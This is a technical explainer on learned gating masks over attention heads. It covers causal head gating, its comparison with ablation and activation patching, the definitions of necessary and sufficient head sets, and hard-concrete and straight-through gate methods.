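# Learned gating masks over attention heads, compared with ablation and activation patching

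## Attention heads, interventions, and the meaning of "necessary" and "sufficient"

Current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network whose attention heads move information from one word of a text to another. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use as a standard test case, has 144 heads, and Qwen3-4B, from 2025, has 1,152. A learned gating mask multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, called its gate. Gradient descent fits the gates while the model's own weights stay frozen, so that the gated model keeps or loses a chosen behaviour, such as solving arithmetic problems. Researchers then interpret the gates as showing which heads the behaviour depends on. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the main method of this kind and used it to sort the heads of several Llama 3 models into those that help with a task,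 those that interfere with it and those that make no difference.

Ablation and activation patching are older families of methods with the same aim as gating. Ablation deletes a head's output or replaces it with a constant. Activation patching replaces it with the same head's output on a different prompt. All three approaches lead to claims that some heads are "important". That word can mean that the model fails without the heads, or that the heads can perform the task without the rest of the model, and a head can easily meet one criterion but not the other.

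### What a head adds to the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running sum to which each layer adds its results. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and the layers affect one another only through it. A layer has attention heads, which work in parallel, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token position separately. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

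A head first multiplies the stream $x_j$ at each position $j$ by a matrix $W_V$ to get a value vector, $v_j = W_V x_j$. At position $i$, it then takes a weighted average of the value vectors at that position and earlier ones, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. It computes the weights $A_{ij}$, which add up to 1, by comparing a query vector at position $i$ with a key vector at each position $j$. Finally, it multiplies $r_i$ by an output matrix $W_O$ and adds the result to the stream at position $i$.

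Most software computes this last step for all heads of a layer at once, by stacking their averages into one long vector and multiplying it by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that the large matrix splits into blocks, one per head, so the product equals a plain sum of separate head outputs. A gate $g_h$ can therefore act on one term of the sum:

$$x_{\text{after}} = x_{\text{before}} + \sum_h g_h \, W_O^h r^h$$

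When every gate is 1, this is the original attention layer. Setting a gate to 0 removes its head, and setting it to a fraction weakens the head. An experimenter can also replace a head's whole term with another vector. None of these interventions changes the model's weights. Nam and colleagues place the gate just before the output matrix, which is equivalent because scaling a vector before multiplying it by a matrix scales the result by the same factor.

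The sum can be checked against real models. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied three models of three to four billion parameters as they labelled sentences from examples in the prompt. On each prompt, the direct contributions of all heads and MLPs to the answer's logit added up to the model's own logit to within 0.05 nats. (A nat is the unit of natural logarithms; one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in probability.)

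Removing a term from the sum changes more than its direct contribution to the final answer, because later heads read the altered stream and compute something different. Layer normalisation also rescales the stream before each part reads it, so the weight of every contribution depends on all the others. The effects of removing heads A and B separately therefore need not add up to the effect of removing both, and testing heads one at a time cannot establish what a set of heads does.

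### Datasets and scores

Attributing a behaviour to heads requires a dataset that defines the behaviour, an intervention on the heads, and a score for the output. The choice of dataset affects which heads are identified. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". Its completion depends on the text being English, the landmark being the Colosseum, and the sentence being about a location. Deleting a head that handles any of these can make the completion wrong, so a list of heads "for factual recall" may well include heads that recognise English.

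Much of the evidence on head importance comes from one narrow dataset, indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". To complete it correctly, a model has to give the indirect object, "Mary", which is the name that appears only once. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small does this. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" is repeated, a second group steers attention away from it, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. They identified 26 heads in seven classes, including "negative name movers", which make the correct name less likely.

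One of three scores that recur in this literature is the log-probability of the target, $\log P(y \mid x)$, for a prompt $x$ and a desired continuation $y$. If the continuation has several tokens, the score is the sum of each token's log-probability given the prompt and the tokens before it. It works for any text with a known continuation, including a worked solution to a mathematics problem, and Nam and colleagues fit their gates to it.

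The logit difference compares the right answer $r$ with one particular wrong answer $r'$:

$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(r) - \mathrm{logit}(r') = \log P(r) - \log P(r')$$

The two forms are equal because softmax divides both probabilities by the same total. On IOI prompts, GPT-2 small has a mean logit difference of 3.56 between the two names, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model ranks the right name above the other on 99.3% of prompts but gives it an average probability of only 49%, because other words are also possible continuations. The logit difference and the log-probability of the right name can therefore change separately. For example, an intervention that made "the" a more likely next word would lower the log-probability of "Mary" but could leave the logit difference unchanged.

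KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) drops the idea of a right answer and measures how far the altered model's distribution $Q$ over next tokens has moved from the intact model's distribution $P$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the model's output distribution has not changed and positive otherwise. Removing a head that hurt performance raises it, as does removing a useful one, so this score alone does not show whether a head was useful.

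The choice of score changes which heads an experimenter finds. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time on IOI, swapping one name for the other to corrupt the prompts. They detected both negative name movers when they scored the results by logit difference, but only one when they used the probability of the correct name and kept everything else the same.

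### Necessary and sufficient sets

Let $M$ be the set of all heads in a model, and let $F(S)$ be the average score when the heads in $S$ run as usual and the experimenter removes all the others. For now, removing a head can mean replacing its output with zero or an average; which replacement to use is a separate question.

- A set $N$ is **necessary** if taking it out of the otherwise intact model destroys the behaviour, i.e. if $F(M \setminus N)$ is low.
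- A set $S$ is **sufficient** if it preserves the behaviour when all other heads are gone, i.e. if $F(S)$ is close to $F(M)$.

A single head is necessary (or sufficient) if the set containing only that head is necessary (or sufficient). The full set $M$ is trivially both, as Chang and Bergen (2025) note in *Bigram Subnetworks*. Both definitions leave the MLPs in place, so a "sufficient" set of heads still relies heavily on them. When Wang and colleagues removed every MLP after the first layer, GPT-2 small could no longer do the IOI task at all.

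"Low" and "close to" need thresholds, and many results fall in between. When Wang and colleagues kept their 26 heads, each only at the token positions where it performs its role, and replaced all other head outputs with averages, the logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10. The set retained 87% of the score, which most people would call sufficient. If removing one head lowers the score by 10%, that head contributes but isn't strictly necessary.

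Even with only two heads, necessity and sufficiency can differ. Suppose one step of a task depends on heads A and B, and everything else the task needs is in place. Each head is sufficient but not necessary if the two are interchangeable, and necessary but not sufficient if they work only together.

| | A and B present | Only A | Only B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable heads | works | works | works | fails |
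| Heads that work only together | works | fails | fails | fails |

If two attention heads are interchangeable for a step in the model's computation, either is sufficient for that step and neither is necessary. An experimenter who removes them one at a time sees no effect and concludes that neither matters. If the heads work only together, each is necessary and neither is sufficient. Removing either one then has an effect, but restoring only one to a model that lacks both does not.

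Both patterns occur in GPT-2 small. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. It can do so only because a previous-token head, in an earlier layer, has written into each position which token came before. Removing either head cuts that route. The name movers are an example of interchangeability. In the intact model, these three heads have the strongest direct positive effect on the answer. Wang and colleagues expected the task to fail when they removed all three, but the logit difference dropped by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. By the removal test, even the full set of three is therefore not necessary. Whether a head is necessary depends on what the model can do without it, which is different from whether the model normally uses it.

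A step can also be spread across so many components that no small group stands out. In the models that Gao and Gao studied, about twenty heads write the class of each example sentence into the position of its label. Each head accounts for at most 5% of the effect, though the twenty strongest together account for 64% to 92% of it. Removing six of the identified heads does no more damage than removing six random heads from the same layers.

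### Minimal sets, and why there can be several

A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller set inside it is also sufficient. This is weaker than being the smallest sufficient set in the model, but stronger than the common check of removing one member at a time and confirming that the remaining set is not sufficient. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish these three conditions with a toy network. It takes two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and combines the outputs of six components by exclusive-or (XOR), under which two equal signals cancel. One component computes $x_2$, two compute $x_1$, two compute $x_1 \oplus x_2$, and the last always gives 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs $x_2$.

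The $x_2$ component alone is sufficient. A pair made of one $x_1$ component and one $x_1 \oplus x_2$ component is also sufficient, because the $x_1$ signals cancel. Both sets are minimal and they share no components, so there is no unique minimal circuit. A third set contains the $x_2$ component and both $x_1$ components. Removing any one of the three makes this set insufficient, but removing both $x_1$ components leaves it sufficient, so a set can pass the one-at-a-time check without being minimal.

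The toy network has this property because adding a component to a working set can break it. If that never happens (a condition Hadad and colleagues call monotonicity) and a single threshold decides both necessity and sufficiency, every necessary set shares at least one member with every sufficient set. Otherwise, removing the necessary set would leave some sufficient set intact, and the model would still work. A single head is therefore necessary exactly when it belongs to every sufficient set. The pair of heads above fits this pattern. If the heads are interchangeable, the minimal sufficient sets are {A} and {B}, and the minimal necessary set is {A, B}. If they work only together, the minimal sufficient set is {A, B}, and the minimal necessary sets are {A} and {B}. Real models are not guaranteed to be monotonic. A negative name mover lowers the correct name's lead, so adding one to a set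 that barely passes the threshold can make it fail.

Sufficient sets of heads can be small. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads for IOI in GPT-2 small and found that three heads were enough at a 90% success threshold. In five models with the same architecture but different random seeds, two were enough. Ten training runs of another small model, Pythia-160m, all reached 91–99% accuracy, but their smallest sufficient sets differed in size. Two runs needed one head, four needed two, and three needed three. In the Pythia run that remained, the smallest sufficient set the search found had five heads.

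Three heads is far fewer than the 26 of Wang and colleagues, mainly because "sufficient" means something different here. The experiment by He and colleagues kept the other heads and replaced the chosen heads' outputs at the last token with their outputs from a second prompt that has a different answer. It counted a success when the model switched to the second answer. A late head's output already reflects the outputs of every earlier head that fed into it, so a few late heads can transfer the answer without being able to produce it alone.

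This second usage is common. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, study why a model continues "The key to the cabinet" with "is" and not "are", and score it by the gap $G$ between the log-probabilities of the two verbs. Their necessity score is the share of the gap that disappears when a component's output becomes its average:

$$\mathrm{Nec} = \frac{G_{\text{intact}} - G_{\text{averaged}}}{G_{\text{intact}}}$$

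Their sufficiency score instead takes the component's output from the matching sentence "The keys to the cabinet", and measures how far the gap moves towards its value for that sentence:

$$\mathrm{Suff} = \frac{G_{\text{intact}} - G_{\text{swapped}}}{G_{\text{intact}} - G_{\text{other sentence}}}$$

They avoid the test of keeping only the candidate heads because "all the other components" is hard to define when the candidate is a single component. That is a fair reason, but it means "sufficient" can refer to two different tests. From here on, a set of heads is "sufficient" if it preserves the behaviour when all other heads are removed, and heads that pass the swapping test "carry" the answer.

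Zero-ablation, mean-ablation, activation patching and a fitted gating mask each produce a list of important heads for the same model and task. If two heads are interchangeable, the lists should differ even when every method is applied correctly. Either kind of ablation, applied to one head at a time, lists neither head. Patching lists both or neither, depending on the direction of the swap. A mask fitted by gradient descent with a penalty on open gates can keep one head and drop the other, and a second fit may keep the other one. For a head with no substitute, all four methods have a good chance of agreeing. Real models contain both kinds of head and many in between, so experiments are needed to find out when the four lists match and why they sometimes don't.

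## How causal head gating fits and reads its gates

A gate near 1 can mean that the behaviour depends on the head, or that the head makes no difference and nothing during fitting moved its gate down. Nam and colleagues designed causal head gating (CHG) to separate these two cases. They fit the gates twice, once with a penalty that pushes all of them towards 1 and once with a penalty that pushes all of them towards 0. A head whose gate stays near 1 in both fits helps with the task. A head whose gate stays near 0 in both fits interferes with it, and one whose gate follows the penalty is irrelevant.

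### The gate and the loss

CHG gives each head $h$ one learned number $z_h$, the gate's logit, which is separate from the logits that the model assigns to words. The sigmoid function turns it into a gate:

$$g_h = \sigma(z_h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_h}}$$

The logit can be any number, while the gate always lies between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 gives a gate of 0.5. The gate multiplies the head's output just before the output projection and has the same value at every token position and on every prompt.

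The dataset $\mathcal{D}$ consists of prompts $x$ with target texts $y$. Gradient descent adjusts the logits to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{D}} \log P(y \mid x; g) \; - \; \lambda \sum_h \mathrm{clip}(z_h)$$

The first term is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which falls as the gated model gives the target text a higher probability. According to *Causal Head Gating (CHG)*, the accompanying code's page on PyPI (the public index of Python software), the loss for a prompt with worked examples covers the target tokens but not the examples. In a pattern-completion task, it covers only the final token.

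The second term, the penalty, lowers the loss as logits rise if $\lambda$ is positive (retention pressure) and as logits fall if $\lambda$ is negative (removal pressure). Nam and colleagues call this L1 regularisation, which usually means a sum of absolute values, but the logits in their penalty keep their signs, so it can push them in either direction.

Because the penalty applies to the logit, it pushes the logit equally hard at every gate value. A small change in the logit changes the gate by $g_h(1-g_h)$ times as much, a factor of 0.25 when the gate is at 0.5 but only about 0.02 at 0.98. A penalty on the gate itself would therefore push the logit about 13 times less at 0.98 than at 0.5, and a gate that started near 1 would hardly move even if its head did nothing.

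The constant push makes a limit necessary. Closing a useful head raises the NLL by a finite amount, but the logit can go on falling forever and the penalty would reward every step. Without a limit, the lowest loss under removal pressure would always come from closing every gate. Nam and colleagues clip the logits inside the penalty so that the NLL remains the dominant term. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, reuse the method to find heads behind confident errors and set the limits at −4 and 4. These correspond to the following gates:

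$$\sigma(4) \approx 0.982 \qquad \sigma(-4) \approx 0.018$$

Once a gate rises above 0.982 or falls below 0.018, the penalty stops pushing it outwards, and only the NLL can move it further. An irrelevant head's gate therefore ends near 0.98 under retention pressure and near 0.02 under removal pressure, so a "closed" gate still lets through about 2% of the head's output. Under removal pressure, closing a fully open head lowers the penalty term by $8|\lambda|$, so the head should stay open if closing it would raise the NLL by more than that.

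### Three fits from one starting point

The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Fit the logits with $\lambda = 0$, so that only the NLL moves them.
2. Copy the result and continue fitting with $\lambda > 0$. The final gates are $G^+$.
3. Copy the result of step 1 again and continue with $\lambda < 0$. The final gates are $G^-$.
4. Compare the two gates of each head.

Both penalised fits start from the same gates, so a difference between $G^+$ and $G^-$ should come from the penalty rather than from chance differences in optimisation.

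While a logit is inside the clipping limits, gradient descent moves it in proportion to

$$-\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{NLL}}{\partial g_h}\, g_h(1 - g_h) + \lambda$$

The first term is positive for a head needed for the task, because opening its gate lowers the NLL. The term is negative for a harmful head. For an irrelevant head it averages zero over the dataset, so only $\lambda$ moves the gate consistently in one direction. If the head's effect outweighs the penalty, the fits end as follows.

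| Head | After the fit with λ = 0 | G+ (retention pressure) | G− (removal pressure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed | near 1 | near 1 | near 1 |
| Harmful | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 |
| Irrelevant | anywhere | near 1 | near 0 |

The $\lambda = 0$ column shows why the unpenalised fit is not enough to label the heads. An irrelevant head's gate can end at any value, including one that looks like the gate of a needed or harmful head. Adding only removal pressure would identify the needed heads, but harmful and irrelevant heads would both be near 0. Adding only retention pressure would identify the harmful heads, but needed and irrelevant heads would both be near 1.

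The paper and the PyPI package use opposite sign conventions for $\lambda$. A positive $\lambda$ opens gates in the paper, whereas the package's "positive L1" stage closes them. Ren and colleagues write their loss with the paper's sign but explain it using the package's convention. They describe $\lambda = +0.1$ as the setting that suppresses unnecessary heads, although under their formula it would open gates.

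### How much a head has to matter

How useful must a head be to stay open under removal pressure? A simplified case gives a rough answer. Hold all other gates fixed, and suppose that the NLL rises in a straight line by a total of $c$ as one gate goes from 1 to 0. Let $p$ be the size of the penalty's push on that head's logit. The gate comes to rest where the two pushes balance:

$$c \, g(1-g) = p$$

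The product $g(1-g)$ is never larger than 1/4. If $c$ is below $4p$, the penalty is always stronger and the gate slides shut. If $c$ is above $4p$, the equation has two solutions, and the upper one is the resting point:

$$g = \frac{1 + \sqrt{1 - 4p/c}}{2}$$

The gate settles at 0.72 for a head with $c = 5p$ and at 0.89 for one with $c = 10p$. At about $c = 57p$ it reaches 0.982, where clipping switches the penalty off. Gates in $G^-$ therefore reflect differences in usefulness only over a limited range. A head that is 100 times as useful as the penalty requires can have almost the same gate as one that is 1,000 times as useful, so small differences between gates near 1 are a poor basis for ranking heads.

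The lower solution is a threshold. For $c = 10p$ it is 0.11, and a gate that starts below it closes even though the loss would be lower with the head open. Under retention pressure, a moderately harmful head can likewise stay open if its gate starts wide open. The unpenalised fit reduces both risks by raising the gates of useful heads and lowering those of harmful heads before any penalty applies. This is a second reason for step 1, besides the shared starting point that Nam and colleagues wanted.

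Ren and colleagues' settings make the threshold very low. They average the NLL over target tokens and the penalty over heads, and set $\lambda$ to plus or minus 0.1. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so $p$ is about 0.0001 nats and $4p$ about 0.0004 nats. A head could meet the threshold if closing its gate made the target token just 0.04% less probable. Random variation between small batches of prompts is probably much larger than this effect, so a real fit will not separate heads so finely. Still, a facilitating label does not imply a large effect.

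The value of $\lambda$ is also hard to interpret without knowing how the code scales the two terms. Nam and colleagues' formula sums the NLL over the dataset, so doubling the number of prompts halves the penalty's relative strength. Averaging the NLL instead removes that dependence, so $\lambda$ values are not comparable between the two formulas.

### Three scores

Nam and colleagues turn each head's pair of gates into three scores:

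$$\text{facilitation} = G^- \qquad \text{interference} = 1 - G^+ \qquad \text{irrelevance} = G^+ \times (1 - G^-)$$

A head's facilitation score is high if its gate stays open despite removal pressure, and its interference score is high if the gate stays closed despite retention pressure. The irrelevance score is high only if the gate is open under retention pressure and closed under removal pressure.

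| Head | G+ | G− | Facilitation | Interference | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

A is facilitating, B is interfering and C is irrelevant. The paper's running text mistakenly swaps the masks in the formula for irrelevance, giving $G^- \times (1 - G^+)$, which would score C at almost 0. The paper's table of roles has the correct formula.

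The swapped product does measure something. Adding up the three correct scores gives

$$\text{facilitation} + \text{interference} + \text{irrelevance} = 1 + G^-(1 - G^+)$$

so the scores sum to 1 except for heads like D, which are closed when the penalty favours opening them and open when it favours closing them. This looks contradictory, but it is possible because the other gates differ between the two masks. D may conflict with a head that is open in $G^+$ and closed in $G^-$. Nam and colleagues say that the two masks do diverge on rare occasions, and suggest richer interactions between heads as a possible cause.

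The scores are graded, and they are commonly turned into labels with a cut-off of 0.5. The PyPI package uses this cut-off by default for its lists of heads, but its table of roles swaps two of the paper's labels. The package calls a head interfering if its gate is low under removal pressure and high under retention pressure, and irrelevant if both gates are low. The gradient argument supports the paper's labels, because the gate of a head that does nothing should follow the penalty, while the gate of a harmful head should tend to stay low even under retention pressure.

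### What the labels license

A facilitating label means that closing the head would raise the loss by more than the penalty saves, *given the other gates in $G^-$*. By then the fit has closed many other heads, some of which may have been able to do the same job. The label therefore does not show that the head is necessary in the sense defined earlier, where an experimenter removes it from the otherwise intact model. (The package and some later work nevertheless call the gates in $G^-$ "necessary" scores and those in $G^+$ "sufficient" scores.)

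If a task needs only one of two interchangeable heads, A and B, closing either one while the other is open barely changes the NLL, so removal pressure pushes both gates down. The loss begins to rise once their combined output is too small. The fit may then keep A open and close B, which labels A "facilitating" and B "irrelevant" although the two do the same thing. It may instead keep B, or, if their outputs simply add up, it could leave both half open. The penalty is the same for two logits of 0 (both gates at 0.5) as for one of 4 and one of −4 (one gate almost open, the other almost closed). A single fit doesn't show whether another outcome was possible, and individual labels vary a great deal between random seeds.

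Sufficiency is a property of the whole set of heads that remain under removal pressure, since each head depends on what the others contribute. The fit does not guarantee that this set is sufficient, because gradient descent trades some increase in NLL for a lower penalty, and the remaining heads may have gates of 0.6 or 0.7. To test sufficiency separately, an experimenter can set the gates above the cut-off to 1 and the rest to 0, run the model, and compare its score with that of the intact model. A set that passes need not be minimal. The fit stops where no small adjustment of the gates lowers the loss, and closing several heads completely might still leave the behaviour intact.

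An interfering label is conditional in the same way. It means that opening the head would make the target text less probable when most other heads are open, as in $G^+$. $G^+$ is closer to the intact model than $G^-$ is, although it also leaves out the other heads that the fit has closed.

A head classed as "irrelevant" may still affect the model's output. Each head has one gate for the whole dataset, so the gate's gradient is an average over prompts. If a head raised the log-probability of the target by 0.1 nats on half the prompts and lowered it by 0.1 nats on the other half, its average effect would be zero and its gate would follow the penalty. The same happens if a head helps at some token positions and does equal damage at others. Splitting the dataset and fitting each part separately would reveal such a head, provided the split separated the cases where it helps from those where it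 does damage.

### Roles across four models and three tasks

Nam and colleagues applied CHG to four models in the Llama 3 family. Llama 3.1 8B is a pretrained model with eight billion parameters. Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.2 3B are smaller models trained partly to imitate larger ones, a process called distillation. The fourth is a version of the 3B model tuned to follow instructions.

The mathematics task used OpenMathInstruct2, a collection of problems with worked solutions. The syntax task came from BIG-Bench, a large set of tests for language models, and the commonsense task used CommonsenseQA, a question-answering dataset. The researchers fitted the gates separately for each combination of model and task, with ten random seeds per combination. The table gives the share of heads that scored at least 0.5.

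| Task | Facilitating | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 25.6% | 63.0% |
| Commonsense | 27.4% | 64.6% |
| Mathematics | 52.6% | 39.0% |

A head cannot score above 0.5 on both facilitation and irrelevance, so these two groups don't overlap, and together they account for 89% to 92% of heads in each task. The remaining heads are interfering or fall below 0.5 on all three scores.

Nam and colleagues conclude that compact, redundant circuits are enough for syntax and commonsense, while mathematics needs more heads because it is more complex and involves several steps. "Compact" is relative, since a quarter of the heads in the 8B model would be about 260, whereas three heads could carry the answer to the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Much of that gap comes from the difference between the tests. The swapping test leaves all the other heads working, but the heads that survive removal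 pressure must do all of the attention layers' work, including reading the prompt and identifying the task.

Complexity may not be the only reason for the large difference between mathematics and the other tasks. A worked solution is much longer than a multiple-choice answer, and the loss as Nam and colleagues write it sums a target's log-probability over its tokens while the penalty stays the same. A head's slight improvement to every token would count 200 times in a 200-token solution and once in a one-token answer, so the head would be more likely to be kept when the penalty favors removal. Averaging over tokens would remove this advantage. A long solution also requires more abilities. Nam and colleagues list English comprehension, mathematical reasoning, chain-of-thought processing (working through a problem in written steps) and producing LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas. The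 52.6% includes heads that serve any of these, so it is not an estimate of how many heads do mathematics.

Within each task, the four models had very similar distributions of scores. Nam and colleagues compared every pair of models on every task and score. The 54 correlations averaged 99.2%, with a minimum of 94.92%. This suggests that the proportions of helpful, harmful and irrelevant heads depend more on the task than on a model's size or training. The correlations cannot show that corresponding heads have the same role in different models. The 1B, 3B and 8B models have 512, 672 and 1,024 heads, which can't be matched one to one, so the correlations presumably compare sorted scores or cumulative distributions.

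Sorted lists also tend to correlate highly, since both rise from beginning to end. For example, numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a correlation of about 0.97 with their squares, although the mean falls from 0.50 to 0.33. An average of 99.2% is higher than that, but it is weaker evidence of similarity than it would be if the scores were matched head by head. The shares in the table are easier to interpret and show a clear difference between tasks.

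### Cost and data

CHG learns one parameter per head, so a fit for Llama 3.1 8B adjusts 1,024 parameters and leaves the model's roughly eight billion frozen. Nam and colleagues report that fitting takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters. Removing the same model's heads one at a time would take 1,024 separate evaluations and would not test combinations of heads. Gradient descent adjusts all the gates together, but it uses more memory than an ordinary run of the model because it calculates gradients through the frozen layers.

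Ren and colleagues measured average times of 39 seconds for Mistral 7B, 58 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B and 88 seconds for Gemma 2 9B. GPU memory peaked at 30 GiB for the Llama model. They used at most 40 multiple-choice questions per dataset, so these times are near the low end. An example on PyPI prepares 50,000 mathematics prompts for training, each with 50 worked examples before the problem. The package's example settings are 500 updates without the penalty and 500 with it, a penalty weight of 0.15, and ten masks.

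CHG needs only problems and their solutions, not matched pairs of prompts or a shared template, which matters for tasks like mathematics. Nam and colleagues give the example of two problems from the MATH dataset. One is to find $\cos 2\theta$ given the sum of an infinite series of cosines, and the other is to find the product of the real parts of two complex solutions. It would be hard to write a template that fits both, or to change one detail in each to isolate the same step of reasoning.

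Causal head gating requires a target text for every prompt, and each head's label is relative to that text. The target can be a wrong answer. Ren and colleagues sorted a model's answers by correctness and confidence, then used those answers as targets. For the group of confident errors, a "facilitating" head is therefore one that helps the model produce the wrong answer.

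## Other ways to learn a mask: hard gates, sampled gates and different objectives

Causal head gating lets a gate end anywhere between 0 and 1, and it fits the gates to make a target text more probable. Many other methods push every gate to be fully open or fully closed by the end of the fit. Some other methods train the mask to destroy a behaviour, sometimes while preserving another. These choices can change which heads a researcher identifies, even for the same model and prompts.

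### What a gate of 0.4 means

A head with a gate of 0.4 still sends its output to later layers, but at a strength that never occurs in the intact model. We can therefore infer little from the gate about what would happen if the head were fully present or fully absent.

Suppose ten heads write nearly the same vector and a task needs about four heads' worth of it. Setting all ten gates to 0.4 supplies the right amount. Rounding the gates with a cut-off of 0.5 closes all ten heads, and the task fails. A cut-off of 0.3 opens all ten, and the signal is 2.5 times as strong as needed. Opening any four heads would have worked, but an experimenter can't tell that from the fitted gates.

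Penalising the sum of the gates doesn't push them towards 0 or 1, because ten gates of 0.4 and four gates of 1 both add up to 4. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, expect penalties on gate size to leave many gates stuck at whatever strength works best. CHG's removal pressure does better in this example because it acts on the logits. Four logits at the upper limit of 4 and six at the lower limit of −4 add up to −8, while the logits of ten gates of 0.4 add up to about −4. However, CHG doesn't require gates to reach either limit.

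The most direct remedy would be to penalise the number of nonzero gates, known as the L0 norm, which is ten in one case and four in the other. But this count changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't use it.

### Hard-concrete gates

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, got around this by making each gate random. Gradient descent then adjusts the odds that a gate is open, and the penalty applies to the expected number of non-zero gates, which changes smoothly with those odds. They call the distribution of the gates "hard concrete". Each gate has a learned number, $\log \alpha$, and the fit repeatedly draws new gate values as follows:

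1. Draw $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute $s = \sigma\big((\log u - \log(1-u) + \log\alpha)/\beta\big)$, where the temperature $\beta$ controls how strongly $s$ clusters near 0 and 1.
3. Stretch the result to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 by taking $1.2s - 0.1$.
4. Replace negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1.

The stretching and clipping are what make exact zeros and ones possible. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $\log\alpha = 0$, a gate is exactly 0 in 23% of draws, exactly 1 in another 23%, and fractional in the rest. Raising $\log\alpha$ to 3 makes it exactly 1 in 86% of draws and exactly 0 in about 1.5%. The chance that the gate is not zero has a simple formula, which serves as the penalty:

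$$P(g_h \neq 0) = \sigma\!\left(\log\alpha_h - \beta \log\frac{0.1}{1.1}\right)$$

Only fractional draws contribute a gradient from the task loss, because a small change in $\log\alpha$ does not move a gate that clipping has set to 0 or 1. These draws help train the mask, but the intended result is a mask of zeros and ones. A mask that works only when a particular gate equals 0.4 will do badly on most draws, so the noise pushes each gate towards very high or very low odds of being open. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) found that their gates ended up almost completely open or almost completely closed, although the penalty pushed them only towards closing.

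### From pruning to frozen models

The first head masks were used to find out how many heads a model could do without. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) multiplied each head by a mask variable but did not learn its value. They set the variables to 0 one at a time in a translation model and found that only 8 of the 96 heads in its encoder (the part that reads the source sentence) made a significant difference. Removing any one of four of these heads improved the translations.

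To remove many heads together, Michel and colleagues ranked them by how steeply the loss changes with the mask variable:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right|$$

Here $\xi_h$ is the mask variable of head $h$. The absolute value keeps a head's good and bad effects on different examples from cancelling, which can happen with CHG's single gate per dataset. Pruning heads in this order removed 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of the heads in BERT, an older language model, without a noticeable loss in performance.

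Voita and colleagues instead learned the mask, using hard-concrete gates in an English–Russian translation model. On film subtitles, they removed 44 of the 48 encoder heads, and BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, fell by only 0.25 points from the full model's 32.4. However, they also kept training the encoder's weights, and some of the remaining heads gained new functions as others were removed. For instance, heads that had attended to neighbouring positions began to track syntax as well. Four heads were therefore enough for the retrained encoder, but they might not have been enough for the original.

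Later work kept the model fixed. De Cao and colleagues, in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020), introduced differentiable masking, in which a small added model reads the hidden layers and predicts which input tokens the main model can do without. Cao and colleagues, in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021), put hard-concrete gates on a model's individual weights and trained only the gates, to test whether the model already contained a subnetwork for a linguistic task such as labelling parts of speech. This method, subnetwork probing, was more accurate at any given complexity than training a small extra network on the model's internal vectors, and on two of the tasks it was much less able to extract an answer from a randomly initialised model. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses the same design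 and rounds the gates to 0 or 1 after training.

### Binary gates with an approximate gradient

A hard-concrete fit still runs the model with many fractional gates. The Gumbel-sigmoid gate with a straight-through gradient avoids them altogether. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, use this version:

$$m_h = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sigma\big((\ell_h + \epsilon)/\tau\big) > \tfrac12 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

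The learned number is $\ell_h$, $\epsilon$ is random noise from a logistic distribution, and $\tau$ is a temperature. The condition holds exactly when $\ell_h + \epsilon$ is positive, so the gate is open with probability $\sigma(\ell_h)$. After the fit, the noise is removed and a head's gate stays open if $\ell_h$ is above 0.

With hard gates, the model always runs with each head either fully present or absent. The jump from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so in the backward pass the straight-through method ignores it and uses the gradient of the underlying sigmoid. Louizos and colleagues had considered this method and objected that it gives biased gradients.

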